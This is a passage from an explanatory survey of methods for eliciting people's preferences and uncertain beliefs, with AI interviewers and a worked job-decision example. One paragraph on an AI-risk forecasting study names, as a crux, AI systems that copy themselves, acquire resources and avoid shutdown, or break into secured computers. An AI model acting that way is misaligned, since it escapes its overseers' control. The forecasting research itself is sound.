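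Blair and colleagues ran two studies with GPT-3.5, allowing at most one return to step 2 and one question in step 4. In one study, 21 people watched a simulated agent pick apples on a grid where it and three other agents each owned an orchard, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. In the other, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The dialogue took 16 to 18 minutes on average, and every participant then labelled 50 cases. The researchers compared the system with a simpler one that chose examples the same way and collected explanations but skipped step 3, and with neural networks trained on up to 30 labels per person.

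| How the system learned | Respectful apple picking | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Guided dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Each apple-picking figure is the average of two accuracies, one on respectful cases and one on disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The networks in the car column received each dilemma as a list of numbers.

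The dialogue needed only four examples in the apple study and six in the car study. It did best in the apple study, where people disagreed more. One participant there judged respect only by whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each, and the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. In the car study, eight of the nine participants wanted to minimise casualties and eight considered traffic rules, so the networks could learn more from the labels. Ana's decision is more like the apple study, since her idea of a good daughter is her own and she won't want to label 30 examples. But the car study shows that an ordinary statistical model trained on enough answers can predict better than a language model given a transcript, at least when the language model is as old as GPT-3.5.

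The reason the guided dialogue helped is less clear. Seven of the 21 people in the apple study went back to step 2, and several said that the model's suggestions had changed how they defined respect. Blair and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to reflection, which helps people express what they value. But all 21 participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so some of the improvement may have come from their adopting features the model had suggested, which would make their labels easier for the model to predict.

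### Long interviews can miss the decision

An hour-long interview can fail to improve a language model's predictions of a person's decisions. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model ask 46 adults ten questions on fixed psychological topics, then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted their choices with 40.0% accuracy when given the full transcript and 39.2% when given no information about the person. Always picking the most common answer among the other participants would have been 40.7% accurate.

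Tailoring the follow-up questions made little difference to accuracy. Of the participants, 26 also answered four follow-up questions that were the same for everyone, and predictions from these were about as accurate (39.4%) as predictions from the tailored ones (40.2%). Su and colleagues then had another language model search the transcripts for evidence on the dilemmas that GPT-5 got wrong. In 85% of these cases, it found nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did make it easier to predict people's personality types.

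The two-hour interviews by Park and colleagues predicted survey answers much better, but survey questions are often about general attitudes, while in a dilemma people have to choose between things they care about. Ana could talk for an hour about her childhood and her working habits without mentioning what she would give up to live near her parent. GATE's interviews lasted only five minutes, but every question was about the task that GPT-4 had to predict. Researchers have also interviewed patients about dilemmas similar to the medical decisions they may face, which seems a better model for Ana's case than a general life story.

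### Training a model to ask better questions

Both GATE and the guided dialogue use language models that were not specifically trained to interview people. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, created training data by working backwards from written profiles of people's taste in films. A large model ordered each profile's entries from general to specific and wrote a question for each entry. It then removed the answers one by one, most specific first, until the profile was empty.

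A finished profile of Ana might show that she wants to live near her family, needs at least €50,000 a year, and prefers to start work early. Removing her preferred starting time leaves an incomplete profile, and asking "When do you like to start work?" would restore the missing entry. This becomes a training example in which the model is given the incomplete profile and should ask that question. Removing the salary next produces another example. In the interview, the model works in the opposite direction, from an empty profile to a full one and from general questions to specific ones.

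Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 7B, on such pairs and let it ask a simulated film lover up to ten questions. They compared the resulting profile with the original using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how much wording two texts share. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The trained model asked about genres and decades first, then about directors and tone, and finally about details such as special effects. Keeping the earlier questions in the profile along with the answers made the trained model repeat itself less. The untrained model also repeated itself less, but its scores fell because its new questions were no more useful than the repeated ones.

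This training has a drawback for a decision like Ana's. When the model asked about something outside the stored profile, the simulated film lover had no answer and the model had wasted a turn. The method therefore favours questions about things that profiles usually contain. A career adviser trained this way might ask efficiently about salaries and commuting but never find out about the choir.

### Whether models ask enough

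Language models often start answering before they know what the person wants. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models had to solve problems from ten existing tests, in subjects from mathematics to social reasoning, and explain the solution in a way that suited a simulated user. One user might want plain language and reassurance, another technical terms. A model could ask up to five questions, which the user answered truthfully without volunteering anything more.

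A second model graded each explanation on every attribute that mattered to the user, and the grades were combined into a weighted sum. Each problem had three versions: the model knew nothing about the user, it could ask, or it received the user's full profile. The final score shows how much of the possible improvement the model achieved by asking:

Score = 100 × (grade after asking − grade knowing nothing) / (grade with full profile − grade knowing nothing)

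If the three grades were 2.9 after asking questions, 3.0 with no information about the user and 4.0 with the full profile, the score would be −10. The score was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of a model and a test (29%), meaning that a generic explanation would have served users better.

The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. Asking more questions was associated with better explanations, but when the models had to ask two, four or eight, their explanations suited users better in social reasoning and worse in mathematics and science. Adapting to the user also led to more mistakes. The models solved 65.2% of the problems with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking questions.

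Unlike Ana's preferences, which determine the answer, these preferences concern how to explain an answer that is the same for everyone. The users were also simulated. When Li and colleagues replaced the people in the GATE study with language models, the methods that worked best on simulated users also tended to work best on real people in the news and email tasks, but not in the moral task. Simulated users may therefore be a poor guide to how an interview about family duty would go.

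### How the choice of model steers an interview

Two models with the same instructions can also lead an interview in different directions. De Lima and Yang (2026) point out in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* that expected information gain doesn't show which facts are worth having, so the language model has to judge this in an open interview.

De Lima and Yang compared the judgments of 11 openly available models in simulated interviews about controversial subjects. At each step, a model could ask about one of seven opinions, four on the current topic and three on other topics. The researchers asked the model whether each opinion was worth pursuing and selected the one with the highest probability of a "Yes". A coin toss decided whether the imaginary interviewee held that opinion. The options and the selection rule worked the same way for every model,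 so any consistent differences between interviews came from the models' judgments.

After 100 steps, the average number of topics covered ranged from 23.4 with one model to 44.7 with another, compared with 32.9 when choosing at random. If this carries over to real conversations, one model might question Ana at length about her parent while another moves on to money, housing and friends, although neither developer intended the difference.

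Models also differ in whether they avoid asking for information the interviewee has already given, and access to the transcript does not guarantee that they will. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average probability of "Yes" for opinions very similar to one the interviewee had confirmed was 0.82 when the model could not see the earlier answers. It fell to 0.26 when the model could see them and the instructions said that repeated information was less valuable, but it was 0.89 when the model could see them without that instruction. The 7-billion-parameter version gave such opinions a probability of 0.96 even with the instruction.

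### Joint inquiry instead of persuasion

A program that asks Ana for her reasons can easily start arguing against them. In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) propose that such conversations should be inquiry dialogues, in which the person and the program reason together. Most formal models of argument describe persuasion, where each side defends its own claim and never attacks its own arguments. In an inquiry, the two can jointly build a single argument, and either may point out weaknesses in their own arguments.

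One example is a travel assistant that offers a user beach holidays in Dubai or Miami. When the user chooses Miami, the assistant asks why and learns that the user objects to labour practices in Dubai. A program that recorded only the choice might conclude that the user likes Miami, but knowing the reason will also help the assistant with later trips to other places.

The program can use argument schemes, templates for common kinds of reasoning, to decide what to ask. One scheme justifies an action by the goal it achieves and the value that goal serves. For example, Ana might say that while her parent is frail, staying will let her visit every few days, which serves closeness to family. Each scheme comes with critical questions that test the parts of the argument. The program could ask Ana whether her parent is in fact frail, whether her working hours would let her visit that often, and whether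 staying would harm something else she values. The first two questions mostly call for evidence, and the last is for Ana to answer.

The program can also point out contradictions. In another example from Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, a user supports the death penalty but opposes abortion because all humans have a right to life. When the program points this out, the user keeps both positions but makes the principle more precise by adding an exception for people who have killed. Under the proposal, people may revise their values in this way as long as the program explores the reasoning with them and doesn't try to persuade them of a particular judgment.

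That condition is hard to enforce. Later in the same example, the program looks for evidence on both the good and bad consequences of legal abortion, but the only studies it presents show that giving women the choice reduces poverty. Each study could be accurate and the selection would still favour one side. A program talking with Ana could mention three studies of regret among people who moved away and none of regret among people who stayed. Most people in the British trial reported following the model's advice, so this kind of bias could affect what people do.

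The proposal is a research programme that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues have not tested on people. They report that language models can already recognise many argument schemes but confuse similar ones and have trouble identifying which critical question an argument answers.

### An interview with Ana

A short interview might combine these ideas as follows. The questions run from general to specific, and all of them concern her decision.

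| Purpose | Question | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find attributes nobody listed | "What makes a good week for you at the moment?" | Lunch with her parent, an absorbing project and choir practice. Money hardly matters, she adds. |
| Find the reason | "What would you lose if you gave up the choir?" | Her closest friends sing in it. |
| Find exceptions | "Is there any situation in which four days a month with your parent would be enough?" | Yes, if her sister moved back home. |
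| Separate a belief from a value | "How likely do you think that is in the next year?" | Perhaps one in four. |
| Test a general statement on a case | "Would you consider the new job if it paid the same as your present one?" | No. She has a loan to pay off, so money matters until then. |
| Check the interpretation | "I've noted that you see your parent out of duty. What is wrong or missing?" | She mostly goes because she enjoys it. |
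| Find out how sure she is | "Which of your answers might be different next month?" | The one about her sister. |

A fixed questionnaire about income, family time and interest would have missed the choir, the loan and the sister. Asking for the reason also showed that Ana cares more about her friends than about singing, so a choir in the new city would not make up for the loss.

Ana's decision could depend on whether her sister moves back. Ignoring the choir, suppose that Ana's weights for income, family time and interest are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if her sister moves back, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 if not. If utilities under the two sets of weights are comparable and there is a one-in-four chance that her sister moves back, the expected utility of moving is 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.58, or about 0.60, and that of staying is 0.25 × 0.57 + 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.61. Moving becomes better for Ana once the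 chance exceeds one in three. At this point, she would learn more by phoning her sister than by answering another question about her values.

### Common failures

An interviewer can ask too many questions, especially about a subject that has already come up. In one of the GATE interviews, after a participant said they liked post-apocalyptic fiction, the openly available model Mixtral asked about almost nothing else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the model asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies. Limiting consecutive questions about one topic and letting the person change the subject would both help.

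Leading questions are harder to notice. "Wouldn't you feel guilty about leaving?" clearly pushes Ana towards one answer, but so does a summary that gives her a motive she never mentioned, which she may accept because it sounds reasonable. In the interview above, the program wrongly attributed her visits to duty. It then asked what was wrong or missing, which made it easier for her to object than "Is that right?" would have. Suggestions can still be useful. In the guided dialogue, they helped some people notice features they had overlooked. A program can reduce their influence by asking an open question first and then offering suggestions that point in different directions.

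A model that stops asking questions too early gives advice that sounds personal but is based on little information about the person. The models in the PrefDisco test usually stopped after one or two questions. A program that did this with Ana might recommend staying as soon as she mentioned her parent. It should at least ask what could change her mind before it gives advice. If she can't answer because she doesn't know what the new work involves, she may need to learn about the job before further questions are useful.

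Many interview systems also keep no separate record of uncertainty. If GATE returned a 0.5 probability that Ana would accept an offer, this could mean that the interviewer never asked about something important, that her answers conflicted, or that she was undecided. Another question would help if the interviewer had missed something, but perhaps not if she was undecided. Programs with an explicit probability model, such as OPEN and GUIDE, track their own uncertainty. A program that stores only text can still mark which statements Ana volunteered, which she agreed to and which she was unsure about. It would mark the one-in-four estimate as unsure and ask Ana about her sister again before she replies to the firm.

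## Drawing out beliefs that cannot be checked in time

Ana can phone her sister to ask about moving back, but nobody can tell her whether the new firm will last five years. She put the chance at 80%, and her careful friend put it at 60%. Before using an estimate like hers, a system should know whether the number reflects what she believes after some thought, and whether that belief is reasonable.

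### Scoring a probability

When an outcome will eventually be known, forecasters use scoring rules. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

B = (p − x)²

Lower scores are better. If Ana believes that the probability is q but says p, she should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

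Her answer doesn't affect the last term, and the first is zero only if p = q, so she does best by saying what she believes. If she believes 80%, her expected penalty is 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying either 60% or 100%. Many simpler rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain difference between p and x, she could expect 0.32 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, call a rule strictly proper if a person gets the best expected score only by stating her true beliefs.

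The score would arrive five years too late for Ana, and some of her beliefs could never be scored. If she stays, for example, nobody will find out how interesting the new work would have been. She has little reason to lie to her own adviser, so she hardly needs a score to encourage honesty. But without one, she gets no feedback on how good her probabilities are, and the system has no way to check whether 80% is a better estimate than 60%.

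### How exact the answer has to be

A system should first work out how exact an answer the decision needs. Suppose that if the firm fails, Ana ends up in duller and worse-paid work in the same distant city, and moving scores 0.3 on income, 0.2 on family time and 0.3 on interest. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, moving then has a utility of 0.27, against 0.65 if the firm lasts. Staying has a utility of 0.57 either way. If p is the chance that the firm lasts, moving is better when

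0.65p + 0.27(1 − p) > 0.57

This holds when p is above 0.30/0.38, or about 79%.

| Chance that the firm lasts | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.498 | 0.570 |
| 79% | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| 80% | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| 95% | 0.631 | 0.570 |

The system can therefore ask Ana whether she puts the firm's chance of lasting above or below 79%, without asking for an exact figure. It could describe a bag with 79 red balls and 21 blue ones, and ask whether she thinks the firm is more likely to last than she is to draw a red ball. It should ask this before telling her which answer favours moving, so that a wish to move can't influence her reply.

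Ana's 80% is barely above the threshold. If it is right, moving is better by only 0.004, or about €400 a year at the earlier rate, so choosing wrongly would cost her little. If her friend's 60% is right, moving would cost her about €7,200 a year. Finding out how firmly she holds her estimate is therefore worthwhile, but making it more exact would help little.

The threshold also depends on her weights, rising to 94% if they are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. If they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, she should stay even if the firm is certain to last, so the system can skip the question. Colson and Cooke note that it may not be worth quantifying an uncertainty that has little effect on the decision.

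### Testing her on questions with known answers

Ana's answers to other questions can show how far to trust her answer to this one. Roger Cooke's classical model, which analysts have used in fields from volcanology to investment banking, relies on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the expert doesn't know. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low. If her percentages are right, about one true answer in ten will fall outside her range.

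Suppose three out of ten fall outside. Colson and Cooke calculate that someone whose ranges were right would do this badly or worse 7% of the time by chance. With four misses the figure drops to 1%, and with five to 0.2%. The classical model uses this probability as the expert's score for statistical accuracy. Since anyone can avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, the model multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges. The second score usually varies between experts by a factor of about three, while the first can vary by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for many misses by giving narrow ranges. The analyst then weights the experts by their combined scores and ignores those whose accuracy is below a cutoff.

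When only one person gives estimates, the system can't weight her against others, but it can still use her record to adjust her ranges. If only seven of Ana's ten ranges contained the right answer, the system might treat her 90% ranges as closer to 70% ranges. Many professionals need a similar correction. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the model between 2006 and 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

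Testing someone's calibration this way takes many questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument that ten questions are too few to establish whether someone is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, which is more than Ana will answer. The questions must also resemble the one that matters, since a person who judges firms well may misjudge her parent's health. And they should be independent, because if all ten concern firms in the same recession, one mistake about the recession could spoil every answer. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for such dependence.

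### A structured interview about one quantity

Calibration questions test Ana's numbers but don't help her arrive at one. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is a package of documents, templates and software for doing that. Oakley, in *Expert elicitation*, who developed it with Tony O'Hagan, describes the task as building a full probability distribution from a few simple judgments. With the quartile method, an interview about how many years the firm will last might go like this:

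1. The system asks for the lowest and highest plausible values. Ana says 1 and 40 years.
2. It asks for the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. She says 12.
3. It asks her to divide each half into two equally likely parts. She says 6 and 20.
4. It fits a curve to these values, tells her what the curve implies, and lets her revise her answers.

Her answers imply a 25% chance that the firm fails within six years. Linear interpolation between one and six years gives a 20% chance that it fails within five, which agrees with her 80% chance that it survives. If the two estimates had disagreed, the system could have asked her which one she wanted to change.

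Ana gives her limits first because starting with her best guess could anchor her and make her range too narrow. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes an anchoring experiment in which about 180 people on training courses judged how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely it was that it had counted more than 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. Ana may likewise be more optimistic about how long the firm will last if the system first asks about 30 years rather than two. The 79% in the question about the bag could also be an anchor, so the system should ask for her own estimate before mentioning it.

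The choice of categories also affects the probabilities people give. In a smaller experiment, participants divided probability among ranges for the number of medals China would win at the next Olympics. The category "less than 60" got an average probability of 0.077. When the experimenter split it in two, the parts together got 0.104. People tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see. This is a risk for the roulette method, in which people place chips in a row of ranges. O'Hagan (2023) teaches this method as one of the alternatives in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*.

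A good interview can make Ana's belief clear and consistent, but it can't ensure that the belief is correct or prove that the numbers match what she believes. As Colson and Cooke point out, elicitation is the only way to learn a person's true beliefs, so there is nothing to compare the answers with.

SHELF also loses some of its benefit when used with only one person. In the main protocol, several experts give separate judgments, discuss them, and then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. SHELF's developers say it needs only trivial modification for a single expert, but Ana would then have no other experts to tell her about the bankruptcy she hadn't heard about.

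### Breaking a belief into nearer questions

A distant question may depend on a nearer one. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) observes that a decision is often a pair of conditional forecasting questions in disguise: what will happen if Ana moves, and what will happen if she stays? The system can divide these further. Suppose the firm's largest customer will decide in March whether to renew its contract. Ana gives renewal a 90% chance. She thinks the firm has an 85% chance of lasting five years with the contract and a 35% chance without it:

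P(lasts) = 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80

The estimate hasn't changed, but part of it can now be tested by March, when Ana will know whether the customer has renewed. She should move if the customer renews and stay otherwise. If the firm will hold the job open until then, waiting raises her expected utility from 0.574 to 0.591, a gain worth about €1,700 a year. Whether the firm will soon change offices is just as uncertain, but waiting to find out gains her nothing if she would say 80% either way.

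The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to draw out a belief that is much harder to check. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their forecasts for 2100. Each participant forecast the chance of catastrophe given each possible answer, and the institute used these forecasts to calculate how informative each question was.

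One of the strongest cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Decomposition therefore showed that very little of the disagreement depended on anything the participants expected to learn by 2030. Part of the disagreement was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. Ana and her friend could have a similar misunderstanding if one of them is thinking about the next five years and the other about whether the firm has any long-term future.

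The wording of a crux can also change what it tests. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether one crux was about an AI whose copies restart automatically when one is switched off, or about an AI that breaks into secured private computers, which would be much harder. In Ana's case, the system should specify whether the firm counts as having "lasted" if a competitor buys it and keeps her on.

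Conditional forecasts can also reflect the reasons for a decision rather than its effects. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is sure that a mask mandate would reduce deaths from COVID-19. She might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. Ana could likewise say that her parent is more likely to be well in five years if she moves, because she would only move if her parent seemed healthy. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. The system could similarly ask Ana to suppose that she accepts the job tomorrow.

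### Scoring people against one another

*Collective Revelation* explains that when there is no outcome to score forecasts against, people's predictions about one another can sometimes take its place. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters with good records into separate groups, and each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If a forecaster expects the other group to look for the truth carefully, her best guess about their answer is her own best estimate of the truth.

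The method can fail if the forecasters expect one another to skip the research. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. If all three write zero, none of them can gain by doing the research alone. Karger and colleagues show that this outcome disappears under certain assumptions, mainly that everyone knows at least one forecaster will always do the research and that the prize is large enough to justify the effort.

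The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions whose answers would be known within weeks, on topics such as oil prices and vaccinations. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. The first could win a bonus for good Brier scores, the second (reciprocal scoring) for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of proven forecasters, and the third only by lottery. On a scale where lower is more accurate, the median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, so reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against real outcomes. It did slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61) when the researchers scored the whole range of values that people had given. This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder, but weaker evidence about how the method performs on questions that never get an answer, where forecasters can't look up recent figures and may all share the same mistake.

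The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

score = log (actual share / geometric mean of predicted shares)

An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose the system asks 100 of the firm's employees whether the firm will last five years. Those who think it will last predict that 70% will say yes, and the doubters predict 50%, since people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A believer expects the average prediction to be below her own 70%, because it includes the doubters' lower predictions. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, and a doubter expects the same of "no" for the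 same reason. If 70 employees do say yes, the mean prediction for "yes" is about 63%, so "yes" scores 0.10 and "no" scores −0.15.

In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of them invented. Those who could earn money through the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than a control group, even when they also got 10 cents for every item they said they knew. The mathematical proof assumes a large sample of people who start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real respondents do this, so the experimental result matters more than the proof.

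Neither method can score Ana by herself, because there is no other group whose median she could predict and no share of answers to compare with hers. The truth serum also rewards sincerity, which Ana hardly lacks, and 100 sincere employees can still be wrong about their firm. Reciprocal scoring could penalise her for using what only she knows. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who has read an obscure article does better to ignore it if the other group probably hasn't seen it. They recommend large groups because, if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But even a large group won't learn what Ana noticed when she met her future manager. A system can still give her a forecast that such a group has already made, for example about the economy, as one piece of evidence.

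### What language models add

Language models can spare people some of this questioning. *AutoElicit* (2024) asks a language model to play an expert and supply prior distributions, the probabilities a statistical model starts with before it is given any data. When there were few examples to learn from, these priors often made predictions more accurate, including predictions of urinary tract infections. Experts could also add what they knew in ordinary language, which improved the predictions further. Ana could tell a similar system, "They've just hired twenty people, and I can't see them closing before their loan is due," and the system could turn this into a probability curve.

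*AutoElicit* aims for accurate predictions, so it benefits from combining the model's knowledge with the expert's. A system meant to record Ana's belief has to keep the two sources separate. If she says that the firm will "probably" survive and the model stores 65% based on text about similar firms, it has recorded its own estimate as hers. The system should describe the curve to her in plain terms, such as "a one in five chance of closing within five years", and store the model's estimate separately.

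Unlike Ana, a language model can answer hundreds of calibration questions in a few minutes. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weighting to a panel of language models answering questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.85% with five calibration questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. The gain is small, and good calibration on chemistry questions may not carry over to predictions about the future of one firm.

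A model can also find base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Suppose 70% of comparable firms last five years, which gives odds of 7 to 3. Ana adds that this firm has a full order book. If a full order book is twice as common among firms that last as among those that don't, the odds double to 14 to 3, a chance of 82%, and she should move. If it is only one and a half times as common, the chance is 78% and she should stay. The system can now ask Ana how unusual an order book like this would be for a firm that was about to fail, which is more specific than asking how confident she is.

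*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on an earlier finding that counter-evidence from a language model, tailored to a person's own evidence, substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In those conversations, the facts strongly favoured one side. The experts and forecasters who argued about AI risk had no such facts, and neither group moved much towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews infers that missing information can't have caused their disagreement, because if it had, so much exposure to opposing views would have changed their minds more. Scientists who have worked on joint studies with their opponents also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't and 41% said it was complicated.

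A change of mind doesn't prove that the evidence was good, either. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their debate opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who thought it was human. This is only a correlation, and being persuaded may have led people to think their opponent was an AI. But if Ana's estimate drops from 80% to 60% after she talks to a model, the system should ask which fact changed it. If she can't name one, the system has reason to doubt the new figure.

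### When to record a belief and when to challenge it

The system should record Ana's estimate if it is coherent, takes account of the available evidence, or could not change the advice. It should also accept a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends ranges when ignorance is the main source of uncertainty. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on up to three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and giving a single number would hide how much you don't know. If Ana puts the firm's chances between 85% and 95%, the advice is the same across the range. If she says between 60% and 90%, the range includes the threshold, and the system should tell her that her beliefs don't settle the decision.

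The system should challenge her if her probabilities contradict each other, or if she has overlooked evidence that could move her estimate across the threshold. Someone who gives a firm a 95% chance of surviving when 70% of similar firms survive may have an excellent reason, so the system should ask for it before challenging the estimate.

Some beliefs are convenient and hard to verify. Suppose Ana would love to go and says her parent will manage perfectly well without her. Nobody can check this in time, and it removes her main reason for staying. The research organisation Forethought discusses such cases in *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative note based on a couple of days' work. The note proposes that an AI adviser may point out a self-serving belief that is hard to verify, and should present it as a bias anyone in the same position might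 have. Its example is the head of an AI company who believes his firm takes safety more seriously than its competitors do.

Ana has a motive to believe that her parent will manage well, but the belief may still be true. The system could ask what she would predict for a friend's parent of the same age and health, which is a version of SHELF's impartial observer for one person. It could also recalculate the advice with a less convenient estimate. If the advice is still to move, the system doesn't need to press her about the belief, but if the advice changes, the system should tell her that it depends on this belief.

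The system could also ask Ana to name in advance what would make her come back, such as a second fall or a hospital stay. After she moves, she could check each month whether any of these things had happened, which would test part of a belief she can't test now. Forethought similarly suggests asking the head of the AI company under what conditions he would pause development, because otherwise his biases might lead him to continue regardless of the warning signs.

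Pessimistic beliefs can also be convenient. Someone who dreads change may be glad to think that the new firm will fail, so a system that questioned only hopeful beliefs would push people towards staying where they are. Whichever way Ana leans, the system should stop questioning her at some point. If she has seen the base rate, considered the friend's parent and still believes that her own parent will manage, the system should record her estimate and reasons, and use them.

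## Ways to represent what a person has said

A system has to store Ana's answers in some form, and the form limits what it can do with them later. Suppose it has five answers to store:

- Income and time with her parent matter about equally to her, income perhaps slightly more.
- She won't live more than three hours from her parent.
- She would take the new job if her sister moved back home.
- She would miss her choir, because her closest friends sing in it.
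- She visits her parent because she enjoys it.

| Form | Part of Ana's profile | How the system reaches a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with uncertainty | Income 0.4 to 0.5, family time 0.3 to 0.4, interest 0.2 | It calculates expected utility |
| Hard and soft rules | "Never more than three hours away, preferably under two" | It removes or marks down options that break a rule |
| Incomplete ranking | Working from home for half the month beats both moving and staying, which she can't compare | It removes every option that another one beats |
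| Short text | "Ana visits her parent because she enjoys it" | A language model reads the text and judges the options |
| Cards | What she looks for when deciding how to spend time with her parent | Ana or a language model judges which option leaves room for these things |

### Weights with uncertainty

If the weight on interest stays at 0.2, any increase in the weight on income reduces the weight on family time by the same amount. Moving then scores 1.2w₁ − 0.52 higher than staying, where w₁ is the weight on income. If every value of w₁ between 0.4 and 0.5 is equally likely, moving is better in two thirds of cases and scores 0.02 higher on average across the whole range. A system can also use a profile like this to calculate regret and the value of asking another question.

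Ana can't easily tell whether 0.45 is the right weight on income. She can judge more easily if the system converts the range into money and tells her that one more day a month with her parent is worth between €1,500 and €2,500 a year to her. If that seems wrong, she can correct it.

Her other answers fit less well. The condition about her sister needs a second set of weights, and there is nowhere to put the reason for her visits. The choir needs a new attribute, and leaving it out could change the advice. Suppose living near her friends gets a weight of 0.1, the other weights shrink by a tenth, and staying scores 1 on the new attribute while moving scores 0. Even with starting weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which favoured moving, the totals are now

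moving: 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585
staying: 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 = 0.613

Staying is better if the friends have a weight of more than about 0.07. The recorded uncertainty about the weights doesn't cover the error of leaving the friends off the list, because it concerns only the attributes that were listed.

### Hard and soft rules

A hard rule excludes any option that breaks it, whatever the option's other merits. This protects Ana if the weights are wrong, since no salary can outweigh the three-hour limit. But it also means a small change can rule out an option. If the train from the new city takes 2 hours 50 minutes and a new timetable adds 15 minutes, the system will drop the job even if the firm doubles the pay.

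A soft rule lowers the score of any option that breaks it. Suppose the system subtracts 0.04 from any option more than two hours from her parent. Moving, which led by 0.02 on average, would then trail by 0.02, and about €2,200 more in salary would make up the difference. GUIDE, the investment program described earlier, combines both kinds of rule with weights.

Rules are easy for Ana to read and correct, and they can include conditions, such as "if my sister moves back, four days a month with my parent are enough". However, they don't rank the options that satisfy all of them, and two rules can conflict.

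### How people reason about a moral choice

People's explanations of their moral choices often combine weights and rules. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get an available kidney. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and explained their reasons. The patient descriptions covered six features, including years of life a transplant would add, number of dependents and time on the waiting list.

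Some participants' reasoning resembled a weighted sum. One gave each patient a point for every advantage and counted dependents and years of life more heavily. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many participants said weighing the features came closest to how they decided. But they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much, so a range of weights would represent their priorities better than exact numbers.

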